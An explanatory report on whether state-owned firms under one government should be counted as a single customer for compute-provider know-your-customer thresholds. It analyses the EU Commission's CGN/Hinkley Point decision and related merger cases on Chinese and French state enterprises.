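# Whether state-owned enterprises under one government should count as a single compute customer

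## What it means to count state-owned firms as one customer

A compute threshold is the amount of computing power at which a provider has to look more closely at a customer. "Compute" means the processing that specialised chips do to train or run artificial intelligence models. The providers are mostly cloud companies and data-center operators, which rent out chips by the hour. Below the threshold, a provider may need little more than the customer's name and a means of payment. Above it, the provider moves the customer into a higher due diligence tier, with fuller checks on who the customer is and how it will use the compute.

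Any rule that sets a threshold for compute use must define the customer whose use the provider adds up and compares with that threshold. This is simple for most buyers but hard for state-owned enterprises (SOEs), because one government may own hundreds of them in unrelated industries. SOEs are firms that a government wholly or majority owns, or otherwise controls as an owner.

### How the thresholds work

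The first detailed know-your-customer scheme for compute providers appeared in 2023, in Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which adapted banks' duties towards their customers to cloud computing. Microsoft had already called for something similar. The scheme's threshold is based on the total number of arithmetic operations a customer uses (FLOP, for floating point operations). A provider can work this out from its invoices, since it bills by the chip-hour and knows which chips it has rented out. For example, a thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in thirty days at full speed. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used for models like GPT-4, then among the largest, so that the rule would apply to only a handful of developers.

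In Egan and Heim's scheme, every customer goes through light identification, and only those at the threshold go through the full procedure. In the full procedure, the provider collects the names of directors and beneficial owners, asks broadly what the compute is for, checks the answers against government registers and lists, and reports customers who fit a high-risk profile. Because use builds up over time, Egan and Heim wanted warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches 100% without completing the checks loses access.

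Governments turn to providers for this work because providers can measure how much computing their customers use. A firm that rents chips in another country receives no shipment for customs officers to inspect. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traced a draft US rule from January 2024 to three worries: hackers working from rented American servers, Chinese companies renting chips that they could not legally buy, and the dangers of very capable AI models, whoever trains them. The draft would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs to the Commerce Department. By November 2026, US export controls themselves included a computing threshold. According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026), a US rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data center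 that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule covers companies that are headquartered in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is. This unit measures the capacity of the chips, while Egan and Heim's measures the work done on them over time. With either unit, someone has to decide which companies' capacity or work to add together.

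### Why a threshold needs a rule for affiliates

A threshold applied separately to each account name is easy to avoid. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began splitting their money across days and accounts, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expected the same in the cloud. A developer might split a large project into pieces that each stay below the threshold, pose as several customers, or hide behind shell companies. A company that wants twice the threshold can also avoid it without hiding anything, by opening accounts in the names of three legally registered subsidiaries.

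The usual method is to count a corporate group as one customer. The provider traces ownership up to the ultimate parent, the entity at the top, and adds together the compute of everything below it. This works well enough for a private group, because the people at the top approve the budgets and can easily move a cluster of chips from one subsidiary to another. Ownership is easy to look up and is a good proxy for how much compute a single decision-maker can direct, which is what a regulator cares about.

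Common ownership does not reliably indicate joint AI work when the ultimate owner is a state. A state telecom operator, the power grid and the shipping line all ultimately belong to the same government. China Daily's *Directory of Central SOEs*, an older list, has State Grid on the same page as an airline group, a gold company, a railway builder and the national salt corporation. The parent-and-subsidiary rule, followed to the letter, makes the salt corporation and the airline group one compute customer, although nobody supposes that they run a joint AI programme.

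The banking test for beneficial owners has the opposite problem. In the US definition that Egan and Heim adopt, a beneficial owner is an individual who holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. No individual holds 25% of State Grid. The test would most likely identify each firm's own executives, who differ from firm to firm, so the provider would count a hundred unrelated customers where the other standard tool counts one.

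### SASAC and the firms under it

A provider that wanted to treat China's central enterprises as one customer would have to keep up with a changing list of large groups and with the subsidiaries of each. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) supervises these groups at national level and acts as their owner on behalf of the State Council, the central government's cabinet. A new data company became the hundredth central enterprise in 2026, as Xinhua noted in *China establishes new state-owned enterprise focused on data* (2026). Six weeks later, on 2 December, China founded a specialty-chemicals group, which brought the number to 101, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国特种化工集团成立 央企数量增至101家*. SASAC announced in its usual wording that it would "perform investor responsibilities" for the new group, as Xinhua reported in *China sets up new central SOE in specialty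 chemicals* (2026).

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on the State-Owned Assets* (2008) gives SASAC its formal powers. In a firm the state owns outright, SASAC appoints and removes the top managers or directors and decides on mergers, break-ups, changes of capital, bond issues and the distribution of profits. In a firm with other shareholders, it nominates directors and votes the state's shares. For the most important firms, it needs the government's approval before a merger or a similarly major step.

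Besides the central SASAC, provinces and cities have their own, which act for their own governments. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *Chongqing Municipal Commission of State-Owned Assets Supervision and Administration* (2026) describes a commission that takes its authority as investor from the city, not from Beijing. Even within one city, the state may own firms through more than one body. The Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau's *关于上海市2026年市级国有资本经营预算（草案）的说明* lists 64 firms in the city's 2026 budget for state capital, of which 43 are under the municipal SASAC, one is under the finance bureau and 20 belong to universities. The SASAC regulations, the State Council's *Interim Regulations on the Supervision and Administration of State-owned Assets in Enterprises* (2019), do not cover state money in banks and other financial institutions. A rule about "firms under the Chinese state" could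 therefore mean the 101 central groups, those groups plus every local state-owned firm down to municipal water companies, or something in between, and the totals would differ enormously.

### Ownership, power to direct, and joint use

Much of the confusion about state customers comes from conflating three questions: whether firms have the same owner, whether the same party can direct them, and whether they actually share compute. The answer to all three is usually the same for firms in a private group, but the answers can differ for two state-owned firms.

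Chinese law clearly assigns ownership of state assets to the state, meaning the whole people. The State Council exercises that ownership, and central and local governments divide the owner's responsibilities between them. Counting by ownership alone would therefore treat State Grid and a Shanghai university's workshop as one customer, which is nearly useless for judging who could train a large model.

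SASAC's power to direct the firms is harder to assess. It does restructure the state sector. In 2026 it merged the oil group Sinopec with China National Aviation Fuel, according to Eastmoney's *中国特种化工集团组建 央企数量增至101家* (2026). Economic Daily's *央企专业化整合更趋“强优新”* (2026) reports more than 1,100 consolidation projects among central enterprises since the start of 2025, involving assets of about 6.8 trillion yuan. An owner that can merge two groups could presumably get them to share a cluster of chips. But the 2008 law does not reserve decisions about renting chips to the owner. A very large contract might count as a "major investment", but in wholly state-owned companies the law leaves those to the company's own board unless another provision says otherwise. The law also forbids SASAC to intervene in a firm's business activities, except when lawfully performing its functions as owner.

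That prohibition may have limited effect. The official reason for creating SASAC was to separate the state's role as owner from its role as manager of society, but a Hoover Institution paper on its founding described it as far from an arm's-length regulator and noted that much about the extent of its power was still unresolved. Asia Society's *State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission* describes SASAC as sharing the supervision of central enterprises with the Communist Party's Organization Department, and adds that its performance ratings strongly influence what the firms do. A provider that reads only the statute may therefore overestimate the firms' independence, while one that reads only about the mergers would underestimate it, because a state that can reorganise a company does not necessarily tell it which servers to rent. EU merger regulators have faced the same problem,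 and they examine whether a state-owned firm has a power of decision independent of the state.

Firms can use compute jointly without being ordered to. They do so if one rents a cluster and the other runs jobs on it, or if both put rented capacity into training the same model. This is a serious possibility in China, where cooperation on AI is official policy for at least some central enterprises. The Star's *China New Growth* (2024) reported that central enterprises set up 17 new innovation consortiums in June 2024, in fields that included computing power networks. In January 2026, SASAC said it would encourage central enterprises to explore "AI+" industry communities, according to Jiang (2026), in *国资委:扎实做好新央企组建和战略性重组*. Membership of a consortium does not show whether the members pool chips or only meet to agree on technical standards, and it is no evidence about the firms that did not join.

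Compute providers know how many chip-hours each account uses, on what kind of chip, and how the chips are connected, but not what the same customer rents from a competitor. Egan and Heim wanted providers to exchange such information and warned that US antitrust law might prevent it. One technique they suggested, private set intersection, lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. It would identify a firm that rents from two providers, but it would miss two state firms working on one model under different names unless the providers had already decided to treat those names as one customer.

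### Two errors and their cost

A counting rule for state-owned firms can over-aggregate by grouping firms that do not act together, which overstates the compute any one decision-maker can use. It can also miss coordination by counting firms separately when they do act together, so a joint effort escapes the threshold because its compute is split among them.

Counting state-owned firms together can give a very different result from counting them separately. Suppose each of the 101 central enterprises rents compute equal to 1% of a threshold for payroll, weather forecasts and customer service. Their combined total is 101%, so they would look like a frontier AI developer even though they are all ordinary office users. If four of them instead each rent 45% and use it all for one model, separate counting puts each firm below even the 50% warning level, although the project uses 180% of the threshold.

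Splitting a project this way has drawbacks that should make it less common. Egan and Heim pointed out that developers prefer a single large cluster with fast connections between the chips to capacity scattered across several data centers. Purchases on the scale they had in mind also usually go through a sales team that will notice them. They expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well past it. If that holds for state firms too, it would be unusual for several of them to each rent a large fraction of the threshold, and a provider that saw this would have good reason to ask about it, whatever the counting rule. The same expectation is also a reason not to add up a whole state sector's use, because most of the total would come from small users.

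Which error is worse depends on what happens when a customer crosses the threshold. If crossing it only means more checks, over-aggregation creates some paperwork for the salt corporation and takes some of the provider's staff time, and a regulator might accept a good deal of both in order to miss fewer joint projects. If it means a report to the government, officials who receive a file on every state firm with a cloud account will have trouble finding the one that is training a large model.

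A licence requirement makes both mistakes more serious. If coordination is missed, the control fails completely, because the four firms at 45% get the compute the licence was meant to withhold. Over-aggregation makes each firm's access depend on what other state-owned firms have bought. The first hundred enterprises sign their contracts freely, and the last needs a licence for a job no bigger than theirs. If access is refused, a grid operator could lose the servers it uses to forecast demand because a telecom company it has no dealings with had used up the allowance.

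## The European Commission's decision on China General Nuclear and Hinkley Point

In 2016 the European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the EU, had to decide how many of China's state-owned firms to count as one company. Electricité de France (EDF) and China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN) planned to build three nuclear power stations together in Britain, which was still an EU member. CGN's own sales in Europe were below the threshold for Commission review. The Commission also counted the sales of the other energy companies under Central SASAC, found that the threshold was met, and approved the deal. *EU Extends Merger Control Requirement for Chinese SOEs* (2016), a client note from the law firm Gide, points out that the Commission had never before treated Chinese state firms in one sector as a single undertaking, EU law's term for a business.

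### The deal and the missing turnover

The European Commission's *Case M.7850* (2016) describes a partnership between EDF and CGN at Hinkley Point, Sizewell and Bradwell. EDF owned the companies behind all three projects. CGN would take 33.5% of the Hinkley Point company, 20% of the Sizewell company and 66.5% of the Bradwell company, with veto rights that gave the two firms joint control of each. EDF wanted a partner to share the cost, while CGN wanted experience of the British nuclear sector and British approval for its Hualong reactor, which Bradwell would use. Central SASAC owned 90% of CGN, and the province of Guangdong owned the remaining 10%.

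Mergers and joint ventures go to the Commission only if the companies' turnover, or annual sales, is large enough. Under the main test in the Merger Regulation, reprinted in the European Commission's *EU Competition Law Rules Applicable to Merger Control* (2014), the companies together must have a worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. A deal that meets this test is still excluded if every company makes over two-thirds of its EU sales in the same member state. A lower set of thresholds covers deals with substantial sales in at least three member states, but the Commission did not rely on it here.

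EDF's worldwide turnover of about €72.9 billion alone met the €5 billion threshold. EDF also had far more than €250 million in EU turnover and did not make two-thirds of it in any one country. The remaining condition was that a second company also have more than €250 million in EU turnover. CGN's business in Europe consisted mainly of 80% stakes in three British wind farms and a recent investment in a French solar company. EDF and CGN told the Commission that CGN was below the €250 million threshold and that they therefore had no duty to notify the deal. The published decision omits CGN's exact figure as a business secret.

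The counting rule mattered because the Commission had authority over the CGN deal only if CGN belonged to a larger group. In that case, the partners had to notify the Commission and wait for clearance before going ahead, or risk large fines. In other recent cases, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions*, a commentary for competition lawyers, the Chinese buyer had enough European turnover of its own for the Commission to take the case without settling which other state firms belonged with it.

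### What Recital 22 changes

For private companies, the calculation is mechanical. Article 5(4) of the regulation requires adding together the turnover of the company itself, its subsidiaries, its parents, its parents' other subsidiaries, and any firms that these hold jointly. The European Commission (2008) explained the method in its Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice, the official guidance on which deals fall under the regulation. One company is another's parent if it owns more than half of the other's capital or assets, can cast more than half of the votes, can appoint more than half of the board, or has the right to manage the business. All of the subsidiary's turnover then normally counts, even if the parent owns only 51% of the company.

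This rule causes the same problem for states as it does for compute customers, because every deal by a state power company would also count the state railway's ticket sales. In *A Single Economic Entity of Chinese SOEs*, Takeda (2018) studied how EU law avoids this. Takeda explains that if majority ownership alone decided which firms belonged to a state's group, the group would expand without limit, and the Commission would review far more deals by state firms than by comparable private ones.

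Recital 22 of the regulation requires equal treatment of the public and private sectors. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose and guide the reading of its articles. For a state-owned firm, the calculation therefore has to cover the "undertakings making up an economic unit with an independent power of decision", regardless of who holds their capital or which rules of administrative supervision apply to them. The phrase was already in the 1989 version of the regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, and was not written with China in mind.

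Under the European Commission's Notice, a state does not count as an undertaking merely because it holds shares in companies. If a state-owned company is "not subject to any coordination with other State-controlled holdings", the Commission counts only the turnover of that company's own group. If several state-owned companies answer to the same independent centre of commercial decision-making, the Commission counts their turnover together. The unit whose turnover is counted can therefore be larger than one company but much smaller than the state.

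To find that centre in CGN's case, the Commission used two criteria from its earlier decisions. The first was whether the firm could decide its strategy, business plan and budget independently of the state. The second was whether the state could coordinate its firms' commercial conduct, either by imposing coordination or by making it easier. For the second, the Commission had previously looked at whether the firms shared board members (interlocking directorships) and whether they had safeguards against sharing commercially sensitive information.

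### CGN's case and the Commission's answers

The partners first cited Article 6 of the 2008 law on state-owned assets, which separates government bodies from enterprises and bars officials from intervening in the enterprises' lawful business. If officials follow that article, CGN manages its own business even though SASAC holds its shares.

The European Commission considered Article 6 too general to settle anything and turned to more specific provisions. SASAC appoints managers and nominates directors. Every year and at the end of their terms, it assesses the managers it has appointed and rewards or punishes them according to the result. Article 12 of the same law lets SASAC take part in major decisions and receive the returns on the assets. The Commission thought this article undermined, and perhaps contradicted, the claim of non-intervention. It accepted that CGN's management prepared the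 strategy, but concluded that SASAC influenced it by reviewing the business and choosing the people who ran it.

The Commission found further evidence in SASAC's rules on investment. Central enterprises had to submit an annual investment plan to SASAC and report any project they added later. SASAC supervised their investment activities and guided them in setting up procedures for investment decisions. The Commission dated these rules to May 2003, but Takeda, on the advice of a specialist in Chinese law, thinks it probably meant a SASAC order from 2006. The error does not change the provisions the Commission quoted, but the error and the Commission's apparent use of the English version of SASAC's website suggest that it was not working directly from the Chinese material.

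The partners next cited CGN's articles of association. Under these, they said, SASAC could remove only the directors it had appointed, and only for improper conduct or for breaking the law or the articles. The published reasoning contains no direct reply to this argument. The argument had an obvious weakness, though, because SASAC appointed seven of the nine directors. An owner that fills seven of nine seats has a board majority whether or not it can later dismiss those directors, and it also decides who replaces them when their terms end.

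The partners also pointed out that CGN shared no directors with SASAC and had an internal policy against giving confidential information to any other state-owned firm. The Commission had looked for these facts in earlier cases, but this time it held that they did not necessarily show independence, because neither would prevent SASAC from influencing CGN's commercial strategy. This reasoning makes sense because an owner that sees two firms' plans and appoints their managers can coordinate them without the firms exchanging plans or directors. It also leaves a state-owned firm with little to offer in its defence, since the safeguards it can adopt itself no longer count for much.

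The Commission then looked for signs that firms in CGN's industry did coordinate. In January 2014 CGN had joined the China Nuclear Industry Alliance with China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation and several supporting bodies. The World Nuclear Association, a trade organisation whose members included EDF, CNNC and subsidiaries of CGN, described the alliance as directed by the Chinese government and designed to eliminate "detrimental or unseemly competition in export markets". In 2015 CGN and CNNC agreed to form a joint venture to develop and sell the Hualong One reactor in China and abroad. The Commission also cited a draft cooperation agreement between EDF and CGN and the minutes of a Hinkley Point board meeting. The published decision omits the relevant passages, so outsiders cannot judge how much they added.

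The alliance is the strongest piece of this evidence because it came from the government, included CGN's closest domestic rival, and concerned exports, which is what CGN was attempting in Britain. The joint venture is weaker evidence because independent companies often form joint ventures. EDF and CGN were forming several in this deal, and no one proposed counting them as one firm.

### The holding and its limits

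The Commission based its conclusion on both criteria. It found that SASAC could interfere with strategic investment decisions and could impose or facilitate coordination "at least with regard to SOEs active in the energy industry". CGN and the other Chinese state firms in that industry therefore did not have a power of decision independent of Central SASAC, and the Commission had to add up the turnover of all companies active in energy that Central SASAC controlled.

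The Commission never calculated the total, because adding one other company to CGN was enough to meet the turnover threshold. That company was China National Chemical Corporation (ChemChina), a chemicals group under Central SASAC. According to a footnote, ChemChina was active in energy, among other fields, because it ran several crude oil refineries, and it had more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. The Commission therefore had no need to look at the oil majors or the grid.

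With the words "at least", the Commission left open whether state firms outside energy were independent. It also left open whether firms under local SASACs belonged to the same unit. That question was relevant because Guangdong held a tenth of CGN, but the answer could not change the result once the central firms had met the threshold. The Commission also confined its conclusion to "the case at hand".

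Once it had jurisdiction, the Commission found few competition concerns. CGN had less than 1% of electricity generation in Great Britain. In the design and manufacture of the reactor part of nuclear plants, Chinese state firms together had more than 30% only under one narrow definition of the market, and about 7% if sales inside China were excluded. Some suppliers feared that the partners would stop buying from them in favour of Chinese state firms. The Commission replied that the new companies would buy only for Britain, while most of the suppliers' markets extended at least across Europe. World Nuclear News' *European Commission clears EDF, CGN partnership* quoted the Commission's finding that Chinese state firms were "barely active" in the related nuclear markets in Europe. The Commission approved the deal without conditions on 10 March 2016, five weeks after the notification.

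The market-share figures use a different grouping of companies from the turnover calculation. They cover CGN, CNNC and other Chinese companies that supplied reactors or reactor parts, including equipment makers and a joint venture involving Tsinghua University. They exclude ChemChina, which does not build reactors. The Commission expressly left open whether the single-undertaking approach also applied to the competitive assessment, because it would have approved the deal under any grouping. Lawyers at Gide, however, told clients that the approach did apply there.

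### Whether a power to influence shows dependence

The Commission's reasoning is weakest where it infers dependence from influence. It wrote that SASAC "has influence on CGN's major decision making" and that CGN therefore lacked autonomy over its strategy, business plan or budget. But a bank that has lent a company a large sum also has influence over its major decisions, and the company may still make those decisions itself.

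There are still good arguments for the Commission's approach. Merger law generally considers the powers owners have, whether or not they use them. When two shareholders each hold a veto over a company's budget, business plan or senior appointments, the European Commission's Notice treats them as sharing control even if neither ever uses the veto. If a private holding company owned 90% of CGN and filled seven of its nine board seats, the Commission would add the sister companies' turnover to CGN's without asking how often the holding company gave orders. Requiring proof of actual orders only when the owner is a state would favour state-owned firms, which is hard to reconcile with Recital 22's aim of equal treatment.

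Proof of orders would also be hard to find. Its absence would not mean much, because managers who know that SASAC will grade them at the end of the year have a strong reason to work out what it wants and do it without being told.

Most of the Commission's evidence on autonomy describes ownership, but Recital 22 is meant to prevent ownership from deciding whether a state-owned firm has an independent power of decision. Any majority shareholder can choose directors, collect dividends and vote on major decisions. If these powers are enough to show that a state-owned firm lacks independence, almost no majority state-owned firm in any country has it, and the recital has no practical effect. The investment rules are also questionable evidence, because the recital sets aside "the rules of administrative supervision" that apply to a firm.

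The recital can also be read less strictly, so that ownership and supervision may be evidence of who makes the decisions without settling the question. This seems the better reading, because it is hard to see what else a regulator could examine. On this reading the details of the supervision matter, and they are mixed. The investment rules quoted in the decision required firms to submit plans and report additions, which is less than needing permission. The Commission relied on an earlier case, *DSM/Sinochem*, for a power of approval, but there it had written only that Chinese legislation and SASAC's website "can be read as suggesting" that SASAC had such powers.

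The Commission's own guidance also supports two different tests. Under the Notice, state-owned firms are counted separately if they are not subject to coordination, which seems to depend on whether the state actually coordinates them. The criterion used for CGN is whether the state could coordinate them. The Commission also explains in the Notice that the rules for adding up turnover are deliberately narrower than its general concept of control, so that companies can readily verify whether a deal falls under its jurisdiction. CGN could easily look up who owned its shares, but it would have had much more trouble predicting that the Commission would treat it and a chemicals company as one unit.

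Angela Zhang, a competition-law scholar, made the best-known criticism of the ruling in *The Antitrust Paradox of China, Inc* (2018), arguing that it contradicts the Commission's previous approach to European state-owned firms. In Takeda's summary, the Commission looks for concrete acts of intervention when the owner is an EU government, but accepts the mere possibility of intervention when the owner is not. EDF itself had benefited from the European approach when the Commission found it independent despite the French state's holdings in a competitor. Zhang argues that the Commission should have shown how the Chinese statutes, investment rules and industry alliance it cited had each actually affected what the firms did.

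Takeda also reports, as a partial defence, that the Commission has less access to information about foreign firms. This is a fair reason to accept indirect evidence, since the Commission cannot easily obtain SASAC's files or question its officials. It is a weaker reason to apply a different standard to Chinese firms than to French ones. The Commission could have kept the same standard and put more of the burden of proof on the firm.

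### How far the "energy industry" stretches

Hardly any of the evidence on autonomy was specific to energy. SASAC appoints and assesses managers and receives investment plans across its whole portfolio. If these powers deprive CGN of independence, they do the same to the airlines and the salt corporation, and the group should logically include every central enterprise. Some practitioners read the decision in a way that supports this conclusion. Adrian Emch, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells in Beijing, told the reporter Michelle Price that the Commission had said SASAC "is effectively the parent company of a Chinese SOE". Global Law Office (2020), a Chinese firm, likewise understood the Commission to have regarded CGN and Central SASAC as the same economic unit.

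A parent's group normally includes the companies it controls in every industry, so the limit to energy had to come from the coordination criterion. But most of the evidence of coordination was about nuclear power, since the alliance was between nuclear companies and the joint venture concerned a reactor. ChemChina was in neither, and nothing in the published reasoning shows SASAC coordinating a refinery with a nuclear plant.

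The Commission relied on Article 7 of the 2008 law to move from nuclear power to the energy industry as a whole. Under that article, the state concentrates its capital in "important industries and key fields" that bear on the nation's economic lifeline and state security, and the Commission described energy as one such industry. But the same words could easily describe telecommunications or railways, so they are no reason to go beyond nuclear power and then stop at energy. The Commission did not define the energy industry or explain why that was the right scope.

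The choice of unit may have decided whether the Commission had jurisdiction. The decision contains no figure for the combined European turnover of Chinese nuclear companies, but they did little business in Europe, and CNNC's reactor projects were in China, Argentina and Pakistan. The turnover of a unit limited to the nuclear industry might well have stayed below €250 million, but if the unit includes oil refining, one additional company is enough to exceed that figure.

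ChemChina raises a second difficulty, because the Commission assigned whole companies to the energy industry without separating out their energy business. The footnote gives ChemChina's turnover in the EU but not the share, if any, that came from refining. On this method, a diversified group belongs to every industry in which it has a subsidiary, and all its sales count in each. A steelmaker with its own power station could presumably count as an energy company too. Experts who discussed Takeda's paper doubted that ChemChina belonged in one economic unit with CGN. Takeda also reports a broader view that the Commission's own criteria hardly support treating all the energy firms as a single unit, and that if this is right, the decision could be seen as political.

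ChemChina was only a convenient example. The Commission could probably have used an oil company such as PetroChina, which had already been in a merger case of its own and was much more clearly an energy firm. But the Commission would still have had to show that oil and nuclear power were a single field of coordination, and the evidence for that was thin. The case for counting CGN with CNNC in reactor exports was much stronger.

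Other critics think the group was too small. The Commission considered only central state-owned firms, and Takeda cites the view that it should also have examined the local SASACs and even private companies influenced by the Communist Party. One scholar Takeda discusses sees state-owned and private Chinese firms as a single "super-trust". Party influence may well be real, but a unit defined by it would include most large companies in China, and Recital 22 calls for a centre of commercial decisions, which is more specific than political influence. Svetlicinii (2024) asks in *The Acquisitions of the Chinese State Owned Enterprises under the EU Merger* whether the concepts of control and single economic entity need revisiting. Zhang goes further and considers the Merger Regulation's framework unsuited to addressing the harm that state ownership can do to competition.

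### What the grouping brings with it

Law360's *Applying EU Merger Control To Chinese State-Owned Entities* (2016) called the ruling a "significant departure" from earlier cases on Chinese firms. A Chinese buyer with almost no European sales might now have to notify a deal because of another state-owned company's sales there. The Wolters Kluwer commentary warned that companies could easily miss this duty, and that a buyer would have to supply information about other state firms in its sector, which it might not be able to get.

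This last problem is also weak evidence about whether the companies belong in one group. A subsidiary in a private group can usually get its sister company's sales figures from head office. If CGN could not find out what ChemChina sold in Europe, the two were probably not planning their business together, although SASAC might still have been able to get the figures from both.

Grouping can also work in the firms' favour. EU law prohibits agreements between separate undertakings that restrict competition, so an agreement between CGN and CNNC may fall outside the prohibition if they belong to one economic unit. A merger between them may also escape review, because under the European Commission's Notice, combining two state-owned companies in the same economic unit is an internal restructuring, which needs no approval. The government-backed alliance that helped to show CGN's dependence aimed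 to reduce competition between Chinese exporters, and the finding of dependence could protect that kind of arrangement. The Wolters Kluwer commentary called this the "other side of the coin" and left open whether the Commission would take its reasoning that far.

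## Other EU merger cases on state ownership, before and after 2016

The CGN decision was unusual because the Commission decided whether a Chinese state firm was independent of the state. In earlier deals by such firms, it had raised the question but approved the deal without answering it. It did the same in another Chinese case five days after approving CGN's Hinkley Point partnership with the French company EDF. The Commission's clearest finding of independence came in an earlier case about EDF.

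### EDF and GDF Suez in Belgium

In 2009 EDF wanted to buy Segebel, a holding company whose only asset was a 51% stake in SPE, Belgium's second-largest electricity company. The largest was Electrabel, which belonged to GDF Suez. The French state owned about 85% of EDF and was also the largest shareholder in GDF Suez, with about 36%. A single government agency, the Agence des Participations de l'Etat (APE), managed both stakes. The Belgian competition authority feared that the country's two main producers would stop competing once they had a shareholder in common. It thought the APE had a motive to encourage this, because France regulated electricity prices at home and the state could earn more from high prices in Belgium.

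The European Commission's jurisdiction did not depend on the answer, since both sides of the deal had enough turnover. The dispute was about whether EDF and GDF Suez would coordinate. The Commission addressed it in *Case No COMP/M.5549* (2009), where it refused to let Belgium review part of the deal. It applied essentially the two criteria it later used for CGN, but asked whether EDF was independent of other firms owned by the same state entity.

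The evidence on directors and information was brief. No state representative sat on the boards of both EDF and GDF Suez, and the representatives had to follow the confidentiality and independence principles that apply to listed companies. EDF added that they made up at most a third of each board and could not veto strategic decisions.

The Commission also looked at how the two companies behaved. It had treated them as competitors in an earlier merger case, and EDF named GDF Suez among its main rivals in France in its annual filing. EDF was also planning gas-fired power plants in Belgium with a capacity of 1,800 to 1,900 megawatts. New plants lower wholesale prices, which would have hurt GDF Suez, the company with the most existing capacity in Belgium. A shareholder that wanted to maximise the two companies' joint profit would have had little reason to let EDF go ahead. This is good evidence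 against the Belgian theory, although EDF had not yet made a final decision to build.

The Commission concluded that EDF had an independent power of decision "in relation to GDF Suez". This is narrower than a finding that EDF was independent of the French state. EDF had acknowledged that the state, through its representatives on the board, helped define EDF's overall strategy, and said that management carried it out day to day.

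The Commission's competition concern was that EDF would drop its own plans to build power plants once it owned SPE. EDF promised to sell one of its two projects immediately, and the other if it did not commit to building it. According to MLex's *Mergers* (2010), the Commission cleared the purchase with commitments.

### Sinochem's antibiotics venture

In 2011 the Dutch company DSM and the Chinese state firm Sinochem agreed to run DSM's antibiotics business as an equally owned joint venture. SASAC held all of Sinochem's shares. In *Case No COMP/M.6113* (2011), the European Commission took its test from earlier cases on firms owned by EU governments, including the German and Austrian states' dealings with two banks. The first step is to establish whether the firm has an independent power of decision. If it does not, the second step is to find the state body at the top and decide which of that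 body's other firms belong to the same unit.

Sinochem argued that SASAC approved only the scope of its business, not its plans or budget, and that it shared no directors with other firms under central or local SASACs. In response, the Commission cited provisions in Chinese law and on SASAC's website, an OECD review, and an academic book on the Chinese economy. It also quoted Sinochem's annual report, which described the group as serving "national political stability, economic development, and social progress". The annual report is weak evidence, because a company could describe itself this way regardless of who approves its budget.

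The Commission wrote that it could not reach a conclusion from this material without representations and evidence from the Chinese state. It also did not need to, because Sinochem had enough turnover of its own.

The Commission calculated market shares twice, once for Sinochem alone and once for all Chinese state firms together. DSM's business and Sinochem had at most 5% of world volume in raw penicillin, but 30–40% when the other state firms were included. In semi-synthetic penicillins, including those firms raised the share from 20–30% to 30–40%. Most respondents to the Commission's questions thought that Chinese state firms were likely to coordinate, although European customers generally said that Chinese suppliers competed to some degree. The Commission approved the deal because enough competitors remained even when the state firms were counted together. Many producers also had spare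 capacity, and most customers already bought from more than one supplier.

### ChemChina's purchases

In 2015 China National Tire & Rubber (CNRC), a subsidiary of ChemChina, bought the Italian tyre maker Pirelli. The European Commission later cited the case as one where it had applied the same test to Chinese state firms. It had approved the purchase on ordinary competition grounds. European Rubber Journal's *EC approves Pirelli takeover* quotes the Commission's findings that the market share increases were modest and that the two companies were not close competitors. A legal commentary on Mondaq, written after the CGN ruling, says the Commission's previous decisions on Chinese state firms raised the question of whether the firms were a single unit but reached no clear conclusion.

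The Commission decided ChemChina's next case just after it had counted ChemChina's turnover with CGN's. On 15 March 2016 it approved ChemChina's purchase of KraussMaffei, a German maker of plastics and rubber machinery. The Commission wrote in *Case M.7911* (2016) that it did not need a definitive conclusion on "the ultimate control and the functional independence of ChemChina".

The two decisions are consistent, because the Commission had limited the first to the case at hand and to the energy industry. But a company could learn very little from them about its own status. Even for ChemChina, being part of CGN's unit in a nuclear case did not settle which unit it belonged to when it bought a machinery maker.

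The KraussMaffei deal included a second Chinese state-owned investor, the asset management company CRH, which was to hold 20–30% of KraussMaffei alongside ChemChina's 50–60%. The Commission described CRH as a passive financial shareholder without decisive influence. If it had treated the Chinese state as one owner for all purposes, it would have counted the two stakes as a single holding. The distinction did not affect the outcome, because ChemChina's own shares gave it sole control, but it shows that the Commission could consider the widest group of state firms for one purpose and still distinguish between state investors for another.

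ChemChina's purchase of Syngenta, a Swiss maker of pesticides and seeds, raised competition problems. The Commission opened an investigation in October 2016 and approved the deal in April 2017. According to a summary of the European Commission's *Mergers* (2017), the Commission required the sale of parts of ChemChina's European business in pesticides and plant growth regulators. ChemChina already controlled Adama, the largest supplier of off-patent pesticides, through ordinary corporate ownership, so Adama's overlap with Syngenta existed whether or not other state firms were counted together with ChemChina.

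On 31 March 2021, SASAC approved a merger of ChemChina and Sinochem under a new holding company, according to CHEManager's *China Approves ChemChina and Sinochem merger* (2021). That made moot a question the Commission had left open, because any rule based on corporate ownership would now count the two as one customer. The merger shows that an owner can combine two customers before case law settles whether they were separate. It does not prove that ChemChina and Sinochem coordinated in 2011 or 2016, since rivals also merge.

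### Counting the widest group without deciding who belongs to it

The European Commission can leave open which state-owned firms belong to the same group if the combined market share of the larger possible group would do no harm. A smaller group within it cannot have a higher share, so the Commission does not have to decide which group is the real one. It described this as a "worst case scenario" in *China National Agrochemical Corporation / Koor Industries / Makhteshim Agan*, on the purchase through which ChemChina acquired the company later renamed Adama. The Commission treated all Chinese state firms in the relevant sectors as one unit, found no concern, and left the question open.

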